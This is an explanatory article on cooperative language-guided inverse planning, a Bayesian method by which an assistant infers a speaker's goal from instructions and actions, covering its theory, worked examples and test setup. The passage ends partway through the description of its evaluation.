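# Cooperative language-guided inverse planning: how an assistant can infer a goal from instructions that may be mistaken

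## What does an assistant have to work out from an instruction?

Cooperative language-guided inverse planning is a way for an AI system or robot to work out what a person wants from what they say and do. The system infers which goal would have led a sensible planner to give the instruction, then helps with that goal. This can mean doing exactly what the words ask, doing more, or doing something slightly different. The method combines ideas from cognitive science, linguistics and game theory. Most work on it assumes that the person giving the instruction has correct beliefs about the world.

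A kitchen has two cupboards, with coffee in the left one and tea in the right. A person at the table (the speaker) tells a household robot (the assistant), "Open the left cupboard for me." The instruction names an action, opening the left cupboard. That action is part of a plan in which the assistant opens the cupboard, and the speaker takes down the jar and puts the kettle on. The plan serves a goal, the state of the world that the speaker wants to reach, which here is presumably having a cup of coffee. The plan seems good to the speaker because of a belief about the world, that the coffee is in the left cupboard.

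The assistant hears only six words of all this and has to infer the rest. Often it can act correctly without doing so, since opening the left cupboard is the right thing to do if the speaker wants coffee and knows where it is. Problems arise when the requested action isn't enough to achieve the goal. The jar may be too high for the speaker to reach, the coffee may have run out, or the speaker may have mixed up the two cupboards.

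People who work with AI coding agents run into the same problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, the researchers found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. These figures cover only coding and may not carry over to kitchens, but they suggest that an assistant can work out a good share of what an instruction leaves out.

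### From actions back to goals

Planning runs forwards: given a goal and a map of the situation, a planner works out what to do. Inverse planning runs the other way, from the behaviour to the goal that would make the behaviour a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another, and wrote it as an application of Bayes' rule:

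P(goal | actions, world) ∝ P(actions | goal, world) × P(goal | world)

The left side is how probable a goal is once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be for someone who had that goal. The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw any actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one.

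In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked destinations, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each destination was. While the path stayed close to the shortest route to both A and B, viewers gave the two similar ratings. Once the dot moved one step past the wall towards A or B, they rated that destination as clearly more likely. The inverse planning models produced similar ratings, and the best of them allowed for the dot's goal changing along the way. The result is good evidence for the principle but much weaker evidence about ordinary life, because the mazes were simple and had only a handful of possible goals.

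To fill in the likelihood term, the observer needs a theory of how people choose. If people always took the best available action, one odd step would rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common formula for many sorts of human behaviour. In its simpler form it reads:

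P(choice | r) = exp(β · r(choice)) / Σ exp(β · r(option))

Here r is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option the person had. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely, whatever their reward. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3, and this percentage approaches 100% as β grows.

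Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to speech by linking each sentence to the courses of action that fit it, then scoring the sentence by what those actions are worth to the speaker. They need this link because rewards depend on what happens, so a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. The assistant can then treat speaking like any other choice, and ask which reward function would make this sentence a good one to choose from the many things the speaker could have said.

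β covers slips and carelessness, and it covers them as random noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that real errors often lean one way. Their example is the Linda problem from psychology. People read about a woman with a history of political activism, and most of them judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Turning β down makes a model less sure of such people without making it any better at predicting them. A speaker who firmly believes that the tea is in the left cupboard is in a similar position. This speaker isn't choosing erratically at all, and will ask for the left cupboard every time.

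### From words back to meanings

Linguists have a parallel theory for speech called the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which listeners interpret words by reasoning about why a speaker would choose them, and speakers choose words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example. Alice says, "I ate some of the cookies," and Bob concludes that she did not eat all of them, although her statement would be literally true even if she had.

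The framework reaches Bob's conclusion in three steps. The first is to model a literal listener, who takes words at their conventional meaning and so, on hearing "some", rules out only the case where Alice ate none. The second is to model a speaker who picks the words most likely to lead this listener to the truth. If Alice had eaten them all, "all" would have been the better choice, because it leaves only one possibility open. The third is to model a pragmatic listener, who knows how the speaker chooses words and reasons that Alice could have said "all" but didn't, so she probably left some.

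Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set the steps out as equations:

Literal listener: P(state | words) ∝ P(state) if the words are true in that state, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: P(words | state) ∝ exp(α · [log P(state | words) − cost of the words]), where the probability inside the brackets is the literal listener's

Pragmatic listener: P(state | words) ∝ P(state) × P(words | state), where the last term is the speaker's

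The second line is Boltzmann rationality again, with α in place of β. The third is Bayes' rule, applied to words instead of the actions used in inverse planning. The cost term accounts for the effort of long utterances.

A small game shows how strong the resulting inference is. A table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker picks out one of them with a single word, "blue". A literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. With α = 1 and equal costs, a speaker who meant the circle would say "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" is clearer. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "square" is equally ambiguous. The pragmatic listener therefore puts 60% on the blue square and 40% on the blue circle, but may still favor the circle if there was already good reason to expect it.

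The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes a language model a better pragmatic listener. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Some boys play", asked whether the speaker believes that not all of them do, and changed only how long each model could think before answering. In 30 of 40 openly available reasoning models, more thinking produced more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became more literal, while DeepSeek's V4 models became less so. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, they found that the models typically accepted the everyday reading early on and dropped it later. Inferences that depend on the situation, such as taking an indirect answer as a yes or a no, held steady or improved in many of the models. Since understanding an instruction in a kitchen depends mostly on the situation, the shift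 toward literal readings is less of a problem for assistants than it first seems, but real models can clearly behave like the literal listener that theorists describe.

Pragmatic inference also depends on an accurate model of the speaker. Sumers and colleagues use the cookie example to warn that if Bob has the wrong model of Alice, he will draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose Alice doesn't know how many cookies there were to begin with. Then she says "some" because it is the most she can vouch for, and Bob can't infer whether any are left. Scontras and colleagues derive an extension for such speakers, in which the speaker chooses words that bring the listener's beliefs into line with the speaker's own, whether or not those match the facts. The simple version above is the special case in which the speaker knows the true state.

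### A goal that only one party knows

Inverse planning and Rational Speech Acts both describe how to interpret someone, but an assistant also has to act. The standard formal setting for this is the assistance game. Later work builds on the definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot act in a shared world, and every step earns both of them the same reward, computed from the human's reward function. The human knows this function, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over what it might be. If the robot watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, rather than learn to want coffee for itself.

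Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to be informative, even if it means giving up some immediate value. In an example from the same paper, the human first makes two office items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either fifty paperclips and fifty staples or ninety of one of them. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, this person would make two staples. A robot that took this choice to mean that staples matter most would make ninety staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 but show the robot that the two items are nearly equal in value. The robot then makes fifty of each, worth 50. With an instruction, the human can convey the same information and give up even less.

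Exact solutions are hard to compute, and for years researchers kept to toy problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible reward settings, mostly in small grid-shaped worlds, while its own building environment has about 10^400. More important here, the original definition has both players observe the current state of the world at every step, so the human's only private knowledge is the goal. In the kitchen, this means that both can see what is inside the cupboards.

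### Why the words fall short even when the speaker is right

An assistant that takes instructions literally can fail a speaker who has made no mistake. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, uses a puzzle in which a human wants one of four coloured gems. Many of the gems are behind locked doors, and a key opens only doors of its own colour. The human asks the assistant for "the red key", but the maze has three. A literal listener has no reason to prefer one over another, and may fetch a key that is useless where the human is going. Only one of the three fits a sensible plan for reaching the gem the human wants, and people who watch the scene tend to see which.

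The speaker had good reason to be brief, since a full description of the key would have taken longer and a cooperative listener can usually infer the rest from the situation. In another of the paper's examples, someone lays three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the listener has to infer from the plates how many are needed.

The assistant needs the plan to recover what the words leave out. The earlier paper *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which a goal gives rise to a joint plan, which assigns actions to both parties, and the instruction mentions a few important steps of that plan. Someone who hears the instruction and sees the movements can then infer the plan and the goal, using inverse planning for the movements and a model of speech for the words.

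Running it backwards does not always identify a single goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that when one action is optimal for two different goals, an observer of ordinary goal-directed behaviour cannot be certain which goal is behind it, however rational the observer assumes the person to be. In their example, a robot helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only correct next move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second, so seeing it can at most double the odds on the first. If the person wants the first shape but the robot initially gave it a probability below one third, the robot will still think the second more likely and build the wrong one. Their remedy is to have the robot assume, as in the cookies example, that the person chose the move partly to be understood.

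In that example, the person knows where the blocks are. But people act on what they believe about the world, and Baker and colleagues described their maze model as a special case in which the mover sees everything, so its beliefs are accurate. Without that restriction, an observer has to infer both the goal and the beliefs from the same behaviour, and a single instruction can have several explanations. Suppose the coffee is in the left cupboard. A speaker might ask for that cupboard because they want coffee and know where it is, because they want tea and wrongly believe it is kept there, or because they want sugar and think it is next to the coffee.

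## How does cooperative language-guided inverse planning infer a goal?

To weigh such explanations, an assistant needs a model of how a goal leads to words and movements. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) combines such a model with a procedure for inferring the goal from the words and movements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the assistance game and let the human speak at any step. As in any assistance game, only the human knows the goal, which is defined here as a set of end states, such as all those in which the human holds the yellow gem.

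Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix a model of the speaker, which leaves the assistant with a planning problem whose only unknowns are the speaker's goal and plan. They decided against computing the best strategies for both players of the game at once, because that is intractable in general and because real people may not play optimally.

### A speaker who plans for two

If the speaker chose words by predicting how the assistant would interpret them, the speaker would need a view of what the assistant believes about the goal, the assistant would need a view of that view, and so on without end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) avoids this regress by looking for a fixed point, where the human's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them each make sense given the other. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and a fairly reliable human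 (β = 5), the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time at the fixed point, compared with 46% when the human acted without regard to what the robot would infer.

But the fixed point is still intractable to compute in general, and there may be more than one. For example, Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who wants either a red or a blue object and has a red button and a blue button. The human could press the button that matches the object's colour or the one that doesn't, and either convention works if the robot interprets the press the same way. Assuming that the human is this sophisticated is also risky. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that a robot that mistakes a human pursuing a goal for a teacher always does worse than a robot that mistakes a teacher for a human pursuing a goal.

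CLIPS avoids the regress by using joint intentionality, the idea from psychology that people who cooperate think about what "we" are going to do and mostly don't track what each believes about the other's beliefs. In the model, the speaker works out one joint plan for both parties, carries out their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. The speaker never simulates the assistant trying to infer the goal. If the goal is to make coffee, the plan might be that you open the cupboard and I take down the jar.

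Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, show how much a joint plan can help a listener interpret a request. They cite an experiment by Grosse and colleagues in which an adult asks a toddler for one of two identical objects. Both are equally far from the child, but one is close to the adult. Toddlers fetch the object farther from the adult more often when the adult's hands are free than when they are full, presumably because an adult with free hands could have picked up the closer one without help. The words are the same in both cases, so toddlers can tell which object the adult wants only by considering how they and the adult would sensibly divide the work.

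In the researchers' own simulations, one agent knew which item in a small grid was the target but could name only one of its features, such as its colour. With nine items, agents that combined pragmatic reasoning with joint planning earned 71.5% of the best possible payoff, compared with 3.7% for agents using a version of Rational Speech Acts and 19.4% for agents that only divided the work sensibly. These figures cover only trials where asking for help was the best move. Both partners also always ran the same model, which isn't guaranteed when a robot works with a person.

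CLIPS takes its joint plan most directly from the 2023 paper by Ying and colleagues, in which an observer outside the team models it as a single agent with one goal and one plan. Ying and colleagues admit that this makes the instruction look pointless, since nobody needs to explain a plan that both parties already share. They defend the simplification as an approximation that takes little computation, and its inferences correlated closely with those of human onlookers (0.965). They also suggest that an assistant inside the team could use it by asking which shared goal would best explain what "we" have done and said so far. CLIPS does this, and since only the speaker knows the plan at first, the instruction now has a purpose.

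### From a goal to a joint plan

Run forwards, the model consists of five random draws:

Goal: g ~ P(g)

Joint plan: π ~ P(π | g)

Actions: aʰ, aʳ ~ P(aʰ, aʳ | s, π)

Utterance: d, c, u ~ P(d, c, u | s, π)

Next state: s′ ~ P(s′ | s, aʰ, aʳ)

The sign ~ marks a random draw from the distribution on its right. The current state of the world is s, and aʰ and aʳ are the actions of the human speaker and the robot assistant. In the fourth line, d is the decision whether to speak, c is a command, which is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' term for a short formal summary of part of the plan, and u is the sentence the speaker produces. The goal stays fixed, while the last three lines repeat at every step.

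The assistant starts with a uniform prior over goals. In the gem puzzle, each of the four gems starts at 25%. In VirtualHome, a household simulator used as the second test, 6 to 12 tasks, such as setting the table for three, start out equally likely. An assistant in a real kitchen could use a better prior, for instance by remembering that the speaker has coffee every morning.

The joint plan is, strictly speaking, a policy. It doesn't list a fixed sequence of moves but gives a probability for every pair of actions in any state the two might reach, so it still applies after somebody takes a wrong turn. These probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula, with costs in place of rewards:

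π(aʰ, aʳ | s) = exp(−β · Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, other pair of actions))

Q is the estimated total cost of reaching the goal if the two begin with these actions, and the sum is over every available pair of actions. The minus sign makes lower-cost pairs more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simplify further by having the two take turns, so that one waits while the other acts. The planner then doesn't have to consider every combination of simultaneous moves, and it can still find the best joint plan.

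### Planning no further ahead than necessary

The inference now depends on Q, which takes a lot of computation. The traditional method solves the whole problem in advance for every possible goal, which is feasible only in the smallest worlds. CLIPS avoids this by building on sequential inverse plan search (SIPS). *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced SIPS for a single person whom the observer watches in silence.

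SIPS assumes that people rarely plan everything out. The modelled person searches for a plan until a limited, randomly chosen budget runs out, carries out whatever partial plan looked promising, and searches again from there. The observer therefore needs only partial plans too. It guesses partial plans for various goals, and extends a guess only once the person has moved past the end of it. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* explains this with the example of a friend who is cooking. You guess the next few steps, perhaps that your friend will preheat the oven and make dough, keep the guesses that fit what happens, and plan a few steps further. According to MIT CSAIL, SIPS ran 20 to 150 times faster than an older method that tried to compute full plans in advance.

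Assuming limited foresight also lets the observer explain failure. In one of the gem puzzles from 2020, a player who wants the blue gem uses up the nearest key to get closer to it, overlooks two other keys that the route requires, and gets stuck. SIPS still infers that the player wants the blue gem, because a player who looks only a few moves ahead could easily make that mistake. An observer who expected perfect planning would treat it as evidence that the player wanted something else.

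CLIPS gets its costs from real-time heuristic search, a family of planning methods that search outwards from the current state and save their results for later searches. In the gem puzzle, the planner searches towards the goal from each state one move away, visiting at most 2¹⁸ (262,144) states. It guides the search with an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. Afterwards, it raises the estimates for the states it passed through. For example, if the most promising route has an estimated total cost of 20, and reaching a certain door costs 6, then the cost from that door onwards must be at least 14. The next search starts with this better estimate and finishes sooner.

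With such a large budget, the estimates come close to the true optimum. In the gem puzzle, CLIPS therefore keeps the speed of SIPS more than its assumption that people plan short-sightedly. The modelled speaker usually plans the whole way to the goal and deviates from that plan at random. In VirtualHome, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues abandoned search because large budgets made it unpredictably slow and small ones made the estimates unstable. They instead derived a formula by hand that counts the items still to fetch and the trips still to make. It works well for laying tables, but someone has to derive a new one for each kind of task.

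### From a plan to a sentence

When the modelled speaker decides to talk, the program plays the joint plan forward for a set number of steps, which produces a list of things that the speaker and the assistant are going to do. Most of these are too trivial to mention. The program keeps only the salient ones, which in the gem puzzle means picking up a key, handing one over or unlocking a door. It then picks a random subset of at most three salient actions (four in VirtualHome), and this subset is the command. One of the commands in the paper looks like this, with its English version beside it:

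`(handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 blue)` = "Hand me the blue key."

The words `you` and `me` stand for the assistant and the speaker. The label `key1` is a placeholder for any key that fits the description. The plan behind the command involves one particular key, but the program removes the object's real name because people seldom supply it. CLIPS can therefore handle a request for "the red key" in the maze with three red keys, because the sentence fits every plan in which the assistant hands over a red key.

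A command can also mention the speaker's own part of the plan. In another example from the paper, the speaker fetches a blue key while the assistant opens a green door. If the speaker mentions both actions, the assistant learns about two steps of the plan from one sentence, although it has to carry out only one.

The last step goes from the command to English, and here Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a large language model in an unusual way. The model never sees the maze and never proposes a goal. It receives 18 examples of commands with their translations (12 in VirtualHome), followed by a new command, and the program reads off the probability that the model would continue with exactly the sentence the speaker said. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what comes before it, so the probability of the sentence is the product of these. The program repeats this for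 every command that the plan could have produced and averages the results, weighting each by the chance that the speaker would have picked that command:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

For this job Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models, which predict text and have had no further training to follow instructions or please users. Such training tends to make a model overconfident, so it gives nearly all the probability to one phrasing and almost none to other normal ways of saying the same thing. In the gem puzzle they used OpenAI's curie, which has 6.7 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have published their code, but nobody can now reproduce the gem puzzle results exactly because OpenAI had withdrawn curie by January 2024.

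The random subset is the main change from the 2023 version, where the speaker always mentioned every salient action that the best plan required of the assistant. That version couldn't account for a person who needed two keys but asked for only one. CLIPS allows for such omissions. The 2023 version also assumed that a speaker who needed help would ask for it 95% of the time and that a speaker who didn't need any would stay quiet 95% of the time, so silence suggested a goal that the human could reach alone. In CLIPS, the chance of speaking is the same whatever the plan, so the assistant learns nothing from silence.

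Neither version models a speaker who chooses the most useful thing to say. Ying and colleagues call their model heuristic, because they decided by hand which actions count as salient, and overly rational, because real speakers forget steps or have a worse plan in mind. They write that a more thoughtful speaker would think of the plans the listener might be expecting and mention whatever distinguishes the real one. CLIPS deals with forgetfulness to some extent, but its speaker still picks at random among the salient actions.

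### Putting words and movements together

Going backwards from all this to the goal is a matter of Bayes' rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the result as follows, with the product running over every step so far:

P(g, π | everything observed) ∝ P(g, π) × Π [ P(state | previous state and actions) × P(words | state, π) × P(speaker's action | state, π) ]

The assistant keeps a list of hypotheses, each with a goal, a joint plan for reaching it, and a weight. At every step, it updates the cost estimates for each hypothesis by searching from the current state. If the speaker has said something, it multiplies each weight by the probability of those words under that plan. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of what the speaker just did, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The term for how the world changes cancels out because it is the same for every hypothesis. A door, for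 example, opens the same way whatever the speaker wants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two gems, A and B, with equal priors, and the speaker says, "Can you pass me the red key?" The assistant already holds every key it might need. The plan for gem A has two salient actions, passing the red key and unlocking a blue door, so the command could be the key alone, the door alone, or both. The language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.05 if the command is the key alone, 0.01 if it is the key and one door, and practically zero otherwise. If all three commands are equally likely, the sentence has a probability of (0.05 + 0 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02 given gem A.

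The plan for gem B requires the assistant to unlock a green door as well. Three salient actions allow seven commands. Of these, one mentions only the key, and two mention the key and one door. The probability of the words is now (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 7 = 0.01. The request is possible under both plans, but it is more likely under the plan for gem A because a speaker who wanted gem B could have asked for more other things.

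Meanwhile the speaker has taken a few steps, which have a probability of 0.30 under the plan for gem A and 0.10 under the plan for gem B. The update comes out like this:

| Evidence | Weight of gem A | Weight of gem B | Probability of gem A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements alone | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Words alone | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.003 | 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 0.86 |

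The movements favour gem A by 3 to 1 and the words favour it by 2 to 1, so together they favour it by 6 to 1. Only these ratios matter, because a long or oddly phrased request lowers the weight of every hypothesis by the same factor. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the words and movements are independent evidence once the plan is fixed, which the model assumes.

The example also shows that, because commands are modelled as chosen at random, a short request is evidence for a short plan, other things being equal. That seems reasonable for someone who mentions most of what they need, but less so for someone who always asks only for the one thing they can't do alone, since they would say the same words whether the plan was short or long.

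### Why the assistant disregards its own actions

The joint plan covers the assistant's actions too, so an outside observer should count them as evidence about the goal, as the 2023 model does. But it would be a serious mistake for the assistant to count its own actions as evidence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that, in earlier work on cooperative inference, an assistant that hasn't moved so far may mistakenly treat its own inaction as evidence that the human's goal doesn't require its help. Suppose the assistant isn't sure what to do and waits for three turns. The speaker can't reach gem A without help, so the joint plan for gem A has the assistant waiting on any given turn with a probability of only 0.2. The speaker can get gem B alone, and the plan for gem B has the assistant waiting with a probability of 0.9. If the assistant treated its own waiting as evidence, three turns would take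 it from even odds to about 99% for gem B, even though the speaker had done nothing. It would then keep waiting, because the speaker doesn't need help with gem B.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same mistake in any system that learns to predict behaviour and then uses its predictions to act. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The system learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the system has to choose without that information, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns a probability of one to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half.

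The solution in both cases is for the assistant to treat its own actions as interventions. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes this as do(a), which means that the action was set from outside and so gives no information about its usual causes. When the assistant waits, it does so for its own reasons, not because the speaker's plan required it. The update therefore uses the probability of the speaker's action alone instead of the joint probability of both parties' actions. The assistant can still learn from what its actions lead to. If it brings a red key and the speaker walks away from the red door, that movement is evidence about the speaker's goal, like any other movement.

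### Unreliable speakers and unequal effort

How much a speaker's movements reveal about the goal depends on how reliably the speaker picks the best action, which the assistant doesn't know in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues represent this reliability with a parameter, β, and give it a prior over 33 values from 1/8 to 32. If the speaker has two actions to choose from and one costs one unit less, a speaker with β = 1/8 takes the lower-cost action 53% of the time, and a speaker with β = 32 takes it practically always. The assistant averages over all 33 values and updates their weights as it watches. After a few clumsy moves, it gives more weight to low values of β and so infers less from the speaker's later movements.

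People also differ in how much of the work they want to do themselves. Someone may ask the assistant to fetch a key from the far end of the maze even when getting it themselves would be quicker. A model that assigned both parties the same cost for every action would explain this request poorly and might infer a different goal. In the gem puzzle, the assistant therefore considers four possible cost functions. In all of them, picking up a key costs the human 5 and the robot 1, and waiting costs 0.6. They differ in whether the human's other actions cost 1 or 2, and in whether unlocking a door costs the robot 1 or 5. For VirtualHome, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a single cost function and adjusted the utterance model to allow for the speaker leaving all the remaining fetching to the assistant.

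### How many goals can it handle?

The assistant evaluates all 528 combinations of four gems, four cost functions and 33 values of β. This gives an exact result under the model, with no sampling error, and is fast enough for problems of this size. But the number of possible commands grows quickly. A plan with 20 salient actions allows 1,350 commands of up to three actions, or 6,195 of up to four, and the language model has to score the sentence against each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce the number with rules of thumb, such as excluding commands in which the speaker does everything. They acknowledge that complete enumeration becomes impractical with enough goals, plans and commands.

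The original SIPS tracks a limited number of guesses, called particles, instead of enumerating every possibility. Each particle pairs a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, the program extends the plans and adjusts the particles' weights to fit the actions. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and poor ones disappear. A goal that disappears early may turn out to be right, so the program also occasionally tries replacements, favouring goals close to the person's current position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that CLIPS could work in the same way, but they chose to compute the exact answer in their tests.

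Particles don't help if the program never proposes the right goal. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. Each round has between 145 and 807 possible English words. Their program proposes words by completing the letters already stacked, much as a phone completes a message, and then uses inverse planning to discard words that don't fit the player's actions. Once the blocks spell "ink", "pink" is an obvious guess. If the player then puts a T on top of the P, that guess becomes implausible, because anyone who wanted "pink" would have left the P free. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan (2024) reports that the program matches the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals and can take as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

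The block game has no speech, though, so it solves only half of the problem for CLIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest handling the other half by having a language model translate the speaker's sentence into a few likely commands within a fixed grammar, instead of scoring the sentence against every possible command. Completing a word is also easier than guessing what someone wants in a kitchen, where there is no dictionary of goals.

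### Where every plan begins

All the plans in CLIPS start from the actual state of the world. The program uses that state to estimate how much effort a goal would take to reach, to predict what the speaker will do next, and to simulate the plan to determine what the speaker might mention. This suits the gem puzzle, because the rules let both players see the whole map.

CLIPS allows for speakers who slip, through β, or leave things out, through the random choice of commands. SIPS also allows for people who don't think far enough ahead. But in both models, people have correct beliefs about their surroundings. In 2020, when MIT CSAIL presented SIPS, Zhi-Xuan hoped that the approach would eventually detect mistaken beliefs as well as mistaken plans, but CLIPS as published has no variable for what the speaker believes. If the tea is in the right-hand cupboard, the model's plan for a speaker who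 wants tea goes to that cupboard, even if the speaker thinks the tea is somewhere else.

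## How does the assistant act on an uncertain goal, and how well did it do in tests?

After updating its probabilities, the assistant may still consider several goals likely, but it has to do something in the meantime. CLIPS works out what each available action would cost under every goal still in play, averages these costs using the goals' probabilities as weights, and takes the action with the lowest average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the rule like this:

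best aʳ = arg min Σ P(g, π | everything observed) × Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)

"Arg min" means the option that makes the expression after it as small as possible. Q is the cost estimate from the inference step. The two parties take turns, so the assistant has already seen the speaker's action aʰ and compares only its own options. It then acts and repeats the calculation from the new state.

The assistant can often choose its next action without knowing the goal. In the earlier example, the plans for gems A and B both have the assistant pass the red key, but only the plan for gem B includes the green door. The assistant can pass the key first and leave the green door until the speaker's movements make the goal clearer.

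### When different goals call for different actions

In one of the gem puzzles, the speaker asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two of them. CLIPS thinks the speaker probably wants the blue gem but may want the green one. Door 2 offers the quickest way to the blue gem, but opening it would leave the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both. With invented costs, and 100 standing for a gem that the speaker can no longer get, the calculation looks like this:

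| Action | Cost if the goal is blue (65%) | Cost if the goal is green (35%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock door 2 | 10 | 100 | 41.5 |
| Unlock door 3 | 13 | 12 | 12.65 |

CLIPS unlocks door 3. With these numbers, door 2 would be the better choice only if the chance of the green gem were below about 3%. But the program saves time by dropping every hypothesis with a weight below 2%, and once a goal has dropped out, the assistant no longer considers how much an action might hinder that goal.

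Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one, known in statistics as Thompson sampling, which picks one goal at random in proportion to its probability and follows the plan for that goal. In the puzzle with two red doors, the sampling assistant unlocked door 2 about 66% of the time. Across all the problems, its plans averaged 9% longer than CLIPS's in the gem puzzle and 22% longer in VirtualHome. An assistant that plans for only one goal can't account for how its actions would affect the speaker's other possible goals.

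Sampling did better than the expected-cost rule in one gem puzzle, where the speaker moved inefficiently toward their goal and CLIPS inferred the wrong one. The expected-cost rule then confidently gave the wrong help, while the sampling assistant sometimes gave the right help by chance. When CLIPS instead kept watching the speaker and updating its probabilities while it helped, it chose the right keys and doors in all 30 gem puzzles. The same failure could occur when a speaker is wrong about where things are, because their route will also look inefficient to an assistant that knows the true locations.

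### Planning as though the goal will soon be clear

The assistant chooses its actions using a shortcut called the Q_MDP approximation. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the planner can see everything that matters. The assistant's problem is harder because the goal is hidden. Q_MDP solves the easier problem, in which the goal is known, once for each possible goal and averages the answers. Each answer assumes that after the next action, both parties will follow the right plan for that goal, as if the assistant were about to learn what the goal was.

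To see how this can go wrong, suppose two keys lie five steps away in opposite directions, and the speaker is equally likely to need either one. Each step costs 1 and each wait costs 0.6. Fetching the right key takes ten steps there and back. If the assistant sets off to the left, the total cost is 10 if that is the right direction and 12 if it has to turn round after one step, which averages 11. Waiting first has a calculated total of 10.6 for either key, on the assumption that the assistant will then know which way to go. The assistant therefore waits, and would keep waiting until one key was at least 70% likely. If the speaker is also standing still, waiting for the key, the odds don't change and the assistant keeps waiting.

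A question would resolve the uncertainty at once, but CLIPS has no way to ask one. Q_MDP would also assign no value to asking, because it assumes the assistant will learn the answer without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing Q_MDP with a planner that considers how each action would change what the assistant knows. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a later method that asks questions when the expected information justifies the interruption.

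### Fifty-five problems and a simulated speaker

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 VirtualHome tasks. In each one, the speaker took a few actions and gave an instruction, and the assistant then had to help. Speakers in the gem puzzles gave only one instruction, since a second would have made the goal too easy to guess. In ten of the VirtualHome tasks, the speaker gave more than one, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!" The household goals included salads and stews, table settings for one to four people, and drinks with matching glasses. Many of these goals differed only in the number or type of an item, so "Can you get two glasses?" might refer to wine glasses or water glasses.

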